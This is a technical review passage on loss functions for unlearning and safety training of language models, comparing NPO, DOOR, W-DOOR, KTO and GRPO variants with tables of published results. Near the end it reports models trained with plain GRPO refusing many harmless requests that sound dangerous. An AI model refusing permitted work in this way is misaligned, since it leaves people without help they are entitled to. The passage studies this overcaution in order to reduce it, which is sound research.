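$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = w \, \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

This is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at 1, because $r$ starts at 1, and shrinks as the harmful response becomes less likely.

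| Fall in the harmful response's log-probability | Weight with $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight with $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.013 | Almost 0 |

Suppose a step at full strength lowers the log-probability by 1. Gradient ascent then needs 20 steps to lower it by 20 and 50 steps to lower it by 50, while NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ needs about 40 and 760 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar pattern for logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO therefore makes the collapse much slower but doesn't rule it out, and it approaches gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

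On TOFU, NPO did much better. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with SFT on retained answers passed a statistical test for resembling a model never trained on those authors while keeping most of its general ability. Surprisingly, the retained answers also improved forgetting, as long as their weight in the loss wasn't too large. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retained answers preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

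The weight has two weaknesses for safety training. First, it depends on how far the harmful response's log-probability has fallen, not on how likely the response was initially. A response with a log-probability of −300 starts with a weight of 1, although the model would never write it, and penalties on such unlikely text cause the most squeezing. Second, the weight depends on length, because the log-probability is a sum over tokens. In a 400-token answer, the penalty loses three quarters of its strength after a fall of 20, which is only 0.05 per token and makes each token about 5% less likely on average.

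Wang and colleagues found that NPO mostly gave high weights to examples whose penalty did little harm to retained text, but it also gave middling weights to some whose penalty did a lot. They tried two versions that set a weight for each token. Token-wise NPO applies the NPO formula to single tokens. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's penalty by $\pi(y_t)^\alpha$, where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the token $y_t$. With $\alpha$ at 5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets 0.03. The penalty therefore fades as the token becomes less likely, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to stopping early.

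The table shows their results for Llama 2 after unlearning 5% of the TOFU authors. The first two columns measure how readily the model reproduces the answers it should forget and those it should keep.

| Training | Answers to forget | Answers to keep | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
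| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Reward for new answers only | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The token-level weights did better on these scores. But in the statistical comparison with a model never trained on text about the authors, NPO came closest to that model, and token-wise NPO did no better than the untouched model. All these runs also included a term that kept the model's predictions on retained text close to the original. Wang and colleagues conclude that current unlearning losses still need such a term.

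The last row of the table shows that when training rewarded new answers without penalising the old ones, the old answers became slightly easier to extract. That is some reason to keep a penalty on harmful text when training a model to refuse, even if most of the effect comes from the reward for refusing.

### When DPO stops teaching refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, apply NPO to safety training. (They are a different group from the one behind Balanced DPO.) They mainly criticise DPO because both halves of its update share one weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value in their experiments, the weight falls to about a ten-thousandth of its starting value when the margin grows by 20.

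A given increase in the margin changes the weight by the same amount whether the refusal became more likely or the harmful answer less likely. Suppose a refusal starts with a log-probability of −60 and a harmful answer with −20. If training lowers the harmful answer to −40 and leaves the refusal at −60, the reward for refusing loses three quarters of its strength, even with $\beta$ at 0.1, although the refusal has become no more likely.

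Their replacement, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), adds two losses together:

$$L_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \frac{2}{\beta} \log\big(1 + r^\beta\big)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on refusals and the second is NPO on harmful answers. In the full method, the refusal examples also contain the first few words of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop partway through one. Leaving that aside, a training step follows

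$$-\nabla L_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - w \, \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

where $w$ is the NPO weight. The reward for refusing now has a fixed weight of 1, and the penalty fades according to its own progress.

Zhao and colleagues print a slightly different gradient, which can't be right. It has an extra factor of $1/\beta$ on the left, although the refusal term contains no $\beta$, and it leaves out the 2 in $w$. The missing 2 affects one of their arguments. For responses of one token, the correct change in the logits is

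$$\eta\,\big[e_{y^+} - w \, e_{y^-} - (1 - w)\,\pi\big]$$

The last term lowers each token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the most probable tokens are lowered most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this term helps the model handle unfamiliar attacks. In their version its coefficient starts at one half, but the correct coefficient, $1 - w$, starts at zero. With the correct coefficient, the first step therefore has the same direction as a DPO step, in which the $\pi$ terms cancel. As the harmful response becomes less likely, the update turns into plain SFT on refusals.

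They also claim that the refusal's logit rises at a constant rate. That would be true if the last term didn't act on the refusal too. Collecting all the terms, the rate is

$$1 - (1 - w)\,\pi(y^+)$$

The table compares the push on a refusal's logit under the two losses when the refusal has a starting probability of 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.1. It leaves out DPO's constant factor of $\beta$, which makes little difference with optimisers like Adam that rescale gradients.

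| Refusal's probability now | Fall in harmful token's log-probability | Push under DPO | Push under DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | Almost 0 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the model has learned to avoid one harmful answer but still hardly ever refuses. DPO has nearly stopped making refusal more likely, while DOOR continues to do so. In the last row both have stopped, DOOR because refusal is already almost certain. DOOR's rate therefore isn't constant, but it falls for a much better reason than DPO's. The inner product between the two gradients remains, so lowering the probability of the harmful text can still lower the probability of a refusal.

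With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty on a long harmful answer nearly disappears once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10. Most of DOOR's training is therefore probably refusal SFT with almost no penalty.

A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". The weight of each token is

$$\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

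where $\pi^*$ is a model that has already had safety training with DPO, and $\tau$ is 5. If that model gives "cannot" 32 times the probability that the reference model does, the token gets a weight of 2. As printed, the W-DOOR loss also applies NPO to each token separately, which keeps the penalty alive much longer in a long answer.

### Results on Llama and Gemma

Zhao and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful prompts. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy they trained to comply wrote the harmful answers. They added 400 ordinary instructions with helpful responses, and gave this harmless data 80% of the weight in the loss.

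The table shows percentages for Llama first and Gemma second. The first three columns show how often each model complies with harmful requests under three kinds of attack: supplying the opening words of the answer, building up to the request over several turns, and adding automatically optimised text to the prompt. HellaSwag is a test of commonsense reasoning.

| Training | Supplied opening | Several turns | Optimised text | Refusals on XSTest | HellaSwag |
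|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 / 34.6 | 52.1 / 55.4 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 40.9 / 42.2 | 57.7 / 53.6 |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1 / 1.0 | 51.1 / 50.5 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 39.6 / 40.0 | 56.4 / 51.3 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 52.1 / 44.6 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 45.6 / 43.8 | 56.4 / 47.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 48.9 / 52.5 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 40.7 / 40.7 | 56.5 / 50.4 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 44.0 / 44.0 | 57.3 / 50.7 |

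SFT on refusals accounted for most of the reduction in compliance when the attack supplied an opening. It cut Llama's compliance from 54.7% to 7.1%, and adding NPO cut it only a little further. The penalty made a clearer difference against optimised text, where DOOR beat SFT by about 5 points on both models. Attacks over several turns still worked about half the time in most cases. On Llama, DOOR resisted only two more of the 94 multi-turn attacks than SFT did.

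DPO did much worse than SFT when the attacker supplied the opening of the response. Zhao and colleagues found that after a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave the words of a refusal a lower probability than the original model did. This supports their argument that DPO teaches refusals poorly, although the drop could also come from the two responses' gradients interacting in a way that makes both responses less likely.

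The results on optimised attacks are weaker evidence than they look, because none of the trained models faced an attack tailored to it. Zhao and colleagues built the attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones.

W-DOOR was the safest overall. Zhao and colleagues found that it suppressed harmful text further into the answer than DOOR did, and they credit its weights on refusal tokens. But W-DOOR also applies NPO per token, which should have the same effect. They didn't test the two changes separately, so it is hard to say why W-DOOR was safest.

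W-DOOR also raised refusals on XSTest by 3 points on Llama and 2 on Gemma, while DOOR left them roughly unchanged. But I wouldn't rely on these numbers. Each method has the same refusal rate on both models to three decimal places, which could be a copying error. The original models' rates of about 40% are also very high for harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe the test as 350 safe queries, but XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so some of the refusals may be of harmful requests, which the model should refuse.

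General ability held up fairly well on Llama. On Gemma every method reduced it, from 2 points for SFT to almost 6 for DPO. Zhao and colleagues plot their results on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, without giving the numbers. They report that gradient ascent substantially lowered scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, and advise against using it for safety training.

The harmless data probably accounts for much of the preserved helpfulness. General ability fell during the first pass through the data and then recovered, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the growing influence of the ordinary instructions. Refusals of harmless prompts also tended to fall with longer training. But no comparison left out the harmless data, so the results don't show how much helpfulness the separate losses would preserve without it.

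### Methods that don't need pairs

The harmful response in a safety pair is often easier to collect than the good one. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negating Negatives* that the preferred responses in public safety datasets are often barely safer than the dispreferred ones, and that some are toxic. Training on the preferred responses can therefore teach the model to write harmful text. SFT on them also lowered the MMLU score of Alpaca, an early chat model, from 38.6 to 33.2.

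Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation, uses human labels only for harmful responses. The model supplies the other side by sampling $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ of its own:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{r^-}(y_i \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{r^+}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Of the two reference models, $\pi_{r^-}$ is relatively harmful, such as the original model, and $\pi_{r^+}$ is more helpful, such as the model from the previous training epoch. The $K$ samples stop the model from collapsing. With ten samples, each gets a tenth of the reward, so a single harmful sample has little effect.

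Averaging won't help if most of the samples are harmful, which is quite possible when a poorly aligned model answers harmful prompts. Duan and colleagues partly deal with this by adding moral instructions to some prompts when they sample. They report that their method produces less harmful and more informative answers on PKU-SafeRLHF than strong competing methods do. But it doesn't separate the reward from the penalty, because one sigmoid still sets the weight for both.

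Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, drops the pairing instead. Each response has its own label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss function is based on the psychological finding that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. This is convenient for a developer who has a log of harmful answers but no matching refusals. But if the reward and the penalty act on different prompts, the $\pi$ terms no longer cancel and nothing offsets the squeezing effect. KTO was one of the baselines in Zhang and colleagues' TOFU tests, and it failed their test of meaningful forgetting when the target was 5% or 10% of the authors. Those results are little evidence about its use in safety training, since it wasn't designed for forgetting.

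### The case for prohibitions

The success of such methods has led Cheng (2026) to argue more broadly, in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, that developers should teach models mainly what people reject, not what they prefer. This is a position paper with no new experiments.

Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking, what they know and why they want it, and these factors interact. No finite set of comparisons can capture all that, so a model learns crude signals instead, such as agreement with the user, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A prohibition, such as a ban on writing malware, is more definite because a reviewer can check it in isolation and it doesn't change with the context. Each new prohibition also shrinks the set of allowed responses without allowing anything an earlier one ruled out. Cheng argues that with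 enough prohibitions, almost any response still allowed will be acceptable.

The point about flattery is good, but the examples don't support the conclusion very well because none of them relies on prohibition alone. KTO uses desirable responses, distributional dispreference optimisation rewards the model's own answers, and NPO did best with retained data. Cheng also cites reinforcement learning that penalises only wrong answers, which is a better example.

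The claim that prohibitions don't depend on context is also doubtful, because a model needs context to tell a request to kill a process from a request to kill a person. Following the prohibitions doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour either, since a model that refuses everything breaks none of the ones in Cheng's examples. Cheng partly concedes this by accepting that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples.

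The biggest problem is that a gradient penalty on one response also changes the others, which a rule could leave alone. The penalty moves probability to other responses, possibly to one that an earlier penalty had suppressed. Cheng expects the probability to go to plausible alternatives that the model already favours. This may work when a capable model does maths, but when a model answers a harmful request, the alternative it favours may be the same harmful answer in different words.

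### Where the probability goes

In an unlearning experiment, Li and colleagues used NPO to try to make a small Llama model forget that one of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset writes in English. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

To see whether this was a fluke, they sampled a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. The most likely answers were the closest in meaning to the answers they wanted to remove. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these answers even more likely. Gradient ascent later wrecked the model, and the probability of all the answers fell, while under NPO the increase lasted.

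They attribute this to the squeezing effect, which Ren notes also applies to unlearning. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since paraphrases of the penalised response became less likely in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, presumably because they shared parameters with it. The difference may be that Li and colleagues tracked answers the model itself favoured, whose probability squeezing would raise most.

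*ReLearn* (2025) reports a similar "probability seesaw" for single tokens. In a Llama 2 model with several likely tokens, NPO pushed down the most likely token and the second most likely took its place. Gradient ascent suppressed more of the likely tokens, until the probability was spread over random ones. In a Gemma model with a single likely token, the penalty led directly to near-random output.

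The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is to penalise the answers the model favours as well. At each position, their token-level method splits the penalty between the target token $y$ and the model's top $k$ tokens:

$$t = (1 - \lambda)\, e_y + \lambda\, q$$

where $q$ is the model's own distribution over those $k$ tokens. The logits then change by $\eta(\pi - t)$ instead of $\eta(\pi - e_y)$. A second version samples whole responses from the model and adds them to the list of things to penalise.

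In the earlier example with four outputs, a plain penalty on the rare harmful phrasing raised "comply" from 0.70 to 0.80 and lowered "refuse" from 0.20 to 0.14. The token method with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $k = 1$ puts half of the penalty on "comply", so "comply" only reaches 0.71 and "refuse" stays at 0.20. If $k = 2$, the method also penalises refusing, and "refuse" falls to 0.17.

Almost any confident answer about an invented author is a leak, so it makes sense to penalise all such answers. In safety training, the model's most confident answer to a harmful request may well be a refusal, so a developer would have to check the samples and penalise only the harmful ones.

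Li and colleagues also tested their methods on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge in which random guessing scores 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Zephyr-7B. All the unlearning methods also trained on retained data.

| Training | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 45 | 58 |
| Gradient ascent | 27 | 28 | 43 |
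| NPO | 27 | 30 | 44 |
| Penalty on top tokens | 26 | 28 | 52 |
| Penalty on sampled responses | 26 | 27 | 54 |
| Scrambled activations | 29 | 27 | 55 |

These methods caused about as much forgetting as NPO, with far less loss of general knowledge. This is a good result, although an older method that pushes the network's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random vector did about as well. A score near chance also doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone.

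Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* that gradient ascent often leaves the knowledge in place and activates previously inactive parameters that suppress it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on a fifth of the material they had tried to remove. This raised Llama-3-8B's score after gradient ascent from 37.6% to 52.4% on hazardous biology and from 35.4% to 59.6% on cybersecurity.

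The paper's method stops training from changing parameters that don't already promote the harmful text. With this method, the biology score of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters barely changed after the same fine-tuning, reaching 31.5%, compared with 42.3% for gradient ascent. But the loss used in these tests came from an existing method, which reached 32.3% without the new restriction. Most of the advantage over gradient ascent therefore seems to come from the loss, and the case for hidden suppressors is weaker than the comparison with gradient ascent implies.

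## Penalised samples in reinforcement learning

Most of the penalties described so far apply to text from a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own samples. Training then penalises a harmful answer about as often as the model produces it, so most of the penalty falls on the most likely harmful answers.

### Penalties in proportion to probability

Each sampled response $y$ changes the logits by its reward times $\eta(e_y - \pi)$. Averaged over everything the model might sample, the change in the logit of output $i$ is

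$$\Delta z_i = \eta \, \pi(i)\,\big(r(i) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Take the earlier model with four possible outputs, and suppose that refusing and deflecting earn a reward of 1 and the two harmful outputs earn 0. The average reward is 0.29. One average step of size 1 gives:

| Output | Before | Reward | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.70 | 0 | −0.203 | 0.63 |
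| Refuse | 0.20 | 1 | +0.142 | 0.25 |
| Deflect | 0.09 | 1 | +0.064 | 0.11 |
| Rare harmful phrasing | 0.010 | 0 | −0.003 | 0.011 |

The model samples "comply" seventy times as often as the rare phrasing, so "comply" gets seventy times the downward push. When the penalty acted only on the rare phrasing, the probability of "comply" rose to 0.80. When it acts on both, the probability of "comply" falls, and most of the lost probability goes to refusing.

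The last row shows the drawback, which is that the rare phrasing becomes slightly more likely even though it earns no reward. Its logit barely moves, and it gains some of the probability that "comply" loses. Reinforcement learning reduces common failures first and has little effect on rare ones.

These are averages. If the model samples the rare phrasing, that single penalty applies at full strength and shifts probability towards "comply", just as it would off-policy. But this happens about once in a hundred samples, and the penalties on "comply" easily outweigh it.

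### One group in GRPO

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and turns their rewards into scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a harmful request eight times. It refuses six times, earning a reward of 1 each time, and complies twice, earning 0. Subtracting the mean (0.75) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.433) gives each refusal a score of +0.58 and each compliant answer a score of −1.73. The refusals total +3.46 and the compliant answers −3.46, so the scores cancel.

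| Refusals out of eight | Score of each refusal | Score of each compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The penalty on each compliant answer grows as such answers become rarer, which partly offsets their rarity. But if all eight responses refuse, or all eight comply, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A variant called DAPO discards such groups, as *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a compliant answer, and the model learns nothing from the other 92%.

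The balance between rewarded and penalised samples also protects against squeezing. If every token is assigned its response's score with equal weight, the $\pi$ terms cancel at the first token, as in a DPO pair, but not after the responses diverge.

Differences in response length can unbalance the rewards and penalties. Suppose the rewarded refusals have 20 tokens each and the penalised compliant answers have 400. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, so the penalties have twenty times the total weight of the rewards. The original GRPO averages within each response first, which restores the balance between responses but gives each token of a refusal more weight than each token of a compliant answer. As a result, the rewards and penalties no longer cancel at the first token.

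GRPO also limits how far it can lower a response's probability before it samples again. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and stops penalising the token once this ratio falls below $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested rewards and penalties separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with eight samples per problem. In one run they only rewarded correct answers, and in another they only penalised wrong ones.

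They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution at all. Each cell gives Pass@1 and then Pass@256, in percent. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that estimates its baseline with a second network.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
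| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Training with penalties alone produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in accuracy, although the model never trained on a correct answer. It also kept Pass@256 at or above its starting level, while training with rewards alone lowered it on all three tests. The claim that penalty-only training beats the original model at every $k$ is slightly overstated, because the two tie at 256 samples on MATH and AMC23. On AIME 2025, Pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

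Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with thinking switched on. Rewards alone didn't improve the model.

One explanation comes from the logit gradients. A penalty shifts probability towards alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and hardly affects near-certain tokens, such as those that follow from routine grammar. A reward lowers the logit of every unsampled token, including those that would lead to a different correct solution.

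This is the opposite of Ren's summary, in which rewards spread probability out and penalties concentrate it. The results differ because Ren rewarded and penalised random sequences, while here the rewards and penalties apply mostly to text to which the model already assigns high probability.

But the gradients can't be the whole explanation. The rewards-only run maximises the total probability of correct answers, and the penalties-only run minimises the total probability of wrong ones. These are the same goal, because

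$$\sum_{\text{wrong}} \pi(y \mid x) = 1 - \sum_{\text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

With unlimited samples, the two runs would have identical gradients. The difference in results must come from having only a few samples per problem, or from practical details such as clipping and the optimiser.

Problems that the model has already solved are a likely cause. Suppose it gives two correct solutions, each with probability 0.5, and so never makes a mistake. With rewards only, a step of size 1 on whichever solution it samples raises that solution's probability to 0.73. That solution is then more likely to be sampled and rewarded again, so chance alone drives the model towards a single solution. Training with penalties only would leave both probabilities unchanged, because there are no mistakes to penalise. The training curves fit this account. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how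 spread out they are, fell quickly with rewards only but stayed close to its original level with penalties only.

### When penalties hold back correct answers

Deng, Ren, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) took a less favourable view of penalties in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They sampled eight answers to each maths question from three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) and kept the questions that had both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and then reset the model.

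For some questions the correct answers became only slightly more likely, and for others they became less likely. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties, many of the correct answers that had gained the least likelihood gained several times as much, but for other questions the correct answers gained less than they had with the penalties.

In the worst cases, the wrong answers were almost right. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but omits 29 when comparing the two lists, so it gives eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the whole response, including the steps it shares with the correct answers.

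Their theory extends Razin and colleagues' analysis of DPO from a pair of responses to a group. For a token $k'$ in a wrong answer, the harm to the correct answers grows with

$$s_{k'} = \sum_i \sum_k \alpha_{k,k'} \, \langle h^+_{i,k},\, h^-_{k'} \rangle$$

where the sums cover every token $k$ of every correct answer $i$. The hidden vectors $h$ and the coefficients $\alpha$ are the same kind as in the CHES score, except that this score doesn't set the coefficients to 1. A version for whole questions adds up the harm from the wrong answers and subtracts the help that correct answers give each other. It identified half of the ten worst-affected questions for one model and six of the ten for another, where random guessing would find about two.

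Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on the tokens with the highest scores. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO without penalties | GRPO with selective penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.5 | 11.7 | – | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1 | 27.0 | – | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | – | 36.3 |

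Removing all the penalties lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, even though it often made the sampled correct answers more likely. So the log-probability of those answers is a poor guide to accuracy. The gains from selective penalties are consistent but small, and the tests are noisy. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the whole average gain comes from one test, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, a difference of five questions out of 40.

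*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use tools. Wrong responses do more harm if they resemble correct ones or if the model gave them a low probability. On-policy sampling makes low-probability responses rare, but they still do harm when they occur.

Near misses may still be worth keeping. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near-miss answers teach a model much more than random wrong ones, and trains a separate model to produce plausible mistakes. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' result, because a near miss shows exactly where the reasoning fails, but a penalty spread evenly over the response does not use that information.

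### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Huo and colleagues argue that the squeezing effect limits what reinforcement learning can discover. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 3,000 to 10,000 problems, and tested them on five olympiad-level sets. Pass@128 on AIME 2025 didn't rise steadily during GRPO training, and they attribute this to squeezing.

Their remedy, SPS, alternates GRPO with short stages that raise the probability of some of the model's own less likely samples. They call these stages inverse reinforcement learning, but the loss is close to ordinary SFT. The following percentages are their Pass@128 results averaged over the five tests, for 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 training problems in that order.

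| Model | Before | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 40.0 | 36.7 / 36.0 / 37.3 | 42.0 / 45.3 / 45.3 |
| 7B | 34.7 | 48.0 / 50.7 / 47.3 | 50.0 / 48.7 / 51.3 |

GRPO lowered Pass@128 for the small model, as expected from the squeezing account, but raised it by at least 12 points for the larger one. Huo and colleagues suggest that this is because small models start with more peaked distributions. They may be right, but they don't test it. SPS beat GRPO in five of the six comparisons. In the exception, SPS's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 was also about half of GRPO's (8.9% against 17.4%).

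The evidence that squeezing is the cause is weak. No run leaves out the penalties, so the rewards could equally well have concentrated the probability, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The proof in the appendix also has a sign error. Lowering the logit of one output and leaving the others unchanged would make all the other outputs more likely, but the proof has nearly all of them becoming less likely. Squeezing happens because the gradient changes the other logits too.

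A direct check compared the log-probability of the model's greedy answers, which it writes by always choosing the most likely token, before and after training. On AIME 2024, the log-probability was −124.3 before training, −122.4 after GRPO and −124.3 after SPS, which is a small change for a whole response. On AIME 2025, the results for three different methods are identical to seven decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

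### Why the findings differ

The three studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues measured whether the model got the answer right, whereas Deng and colleagues measured whether particular correct answers became more likely. A penalty can keep the sampled correct solutions from becoming more likely while raising the likelihood of others that are just as good. When Deng and colleagues measured accuracy, they also found that penalties helped. Huo and colleagues observed a loss of variety in the smaller model, but their experiments don't show whether the penalties caused it.

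How well a penalty works also depends on the starting model. Penalising an answer shifts probability to the other answers the model was already likely to give, so it works well when the next most likely answer is often correct. Zhu and colleagues limit their recommendation to models with a strong prior, such as the Qwen models, which are unusually good at maths for their size.

### From maths problems to refusals

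For a harmful request, the next most likely response may just reword the harmful answer, as happened in the unlearning experiment with NPO. On-policy training has an advantage over a fixed dataset here, because the model starts to sample the reworded answer once it becomes likely, and training then penalises that answer too. A fixed dataset doesn't gain new examples as the model changes.

Preserving unlikely answers is useful in maths, where one correct answer in 256 attempts counts as a success, but it can be risky in safety training, because an attacker also needs only one success. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A method that preserves the model's range of answers could therefore preserve the harmful ones, and a good Pass@256 score in maths is no evidence that the method would be safe.

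The biggest difference between maths and safety training is how easily a model can earn the reward. Every maths problem needs its own solution, but "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" earns full reward on every harmful request. Training can therefore concentrate the model's probability on one short template without lowering its reward. Soon nearly every group consists of eight refusals, all the scores are zero, and the model stops learning before it has had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

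Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in safety training with reinforcement learning in *DeShortcut-Align*. The reward rose quickly in the first 40 steps. Over the next 60 steps, it stayed close to its maximum while the model refused more and more harmless requests. After about 100 steps, the training signal had mostly faded.

### Rewarding help as well as refusal

The obvious fix is to reward the model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge, with separate instructions for the two kinds of request. To get harmless requests that are hard enough, they find the words in a harmful request that most affect the refusal, then have a language model write a harmless request containing them. They also add a term that rewards consistent behaviour when the usual chat formatting is missing.

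They trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B, all of which reason before answering. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | Maths, code and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | None | 46.4 | 1.7 | 67.7 |
| | Plain GRPO | 99.9 | 74.3 | 63.9 |
| | Full method | 97.1 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B | None | 60.9 | 3.0 | 74.8 |
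| | Plain GRPO | 99.5 | 42.3 | 73.9 |
| | Full method | 95.0 | 20.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 70.8 | 12.3 | 81.8 |
| | Plain GRPO | 99.6 | 34.0 | 77.7 |
| | Full method | 98.3 | 18.7 | 78.5 |

Plain GRPO made the 7B model almost perfectly safe, but the model refused most harmless requests that sound dangerous. The full method more than halved this over-refusal and lowered safety by about 3 points. Most of the improvement came from the new harmless prompts. Over-refusal was 70.0% without them and 28.7% without the formatting term, which is slightly lower than with the full method. A reward for helping reduces over-refusal only if the training prompts include requests the model would otherwise refuse. Even with such prompts, the 7B model refused 31% of harmless requests, compared with under 2% before safety training.

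Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that measured damage from unlearning, got much lower over-refusal in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. Their models can look up a document of safety rules before answering. For a harmful prompt, a safe response earns 1.5 points and an unsafe one earns 0. For a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, a safe response earns 0.5 points and helping earns another 1.0.

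A refusal of a harmless prompt therefore still earns 0.5, but GRPO's scoring largely cancels the effect of this partial reward. If six of eight responses help and two refuse, the helpful ones earn 1.5 and the refusals 0.5, and their scores are again +0.58 and −1.73. The partial reward makes a difference only if the group also contains an unsafe answer, which scores lower still.

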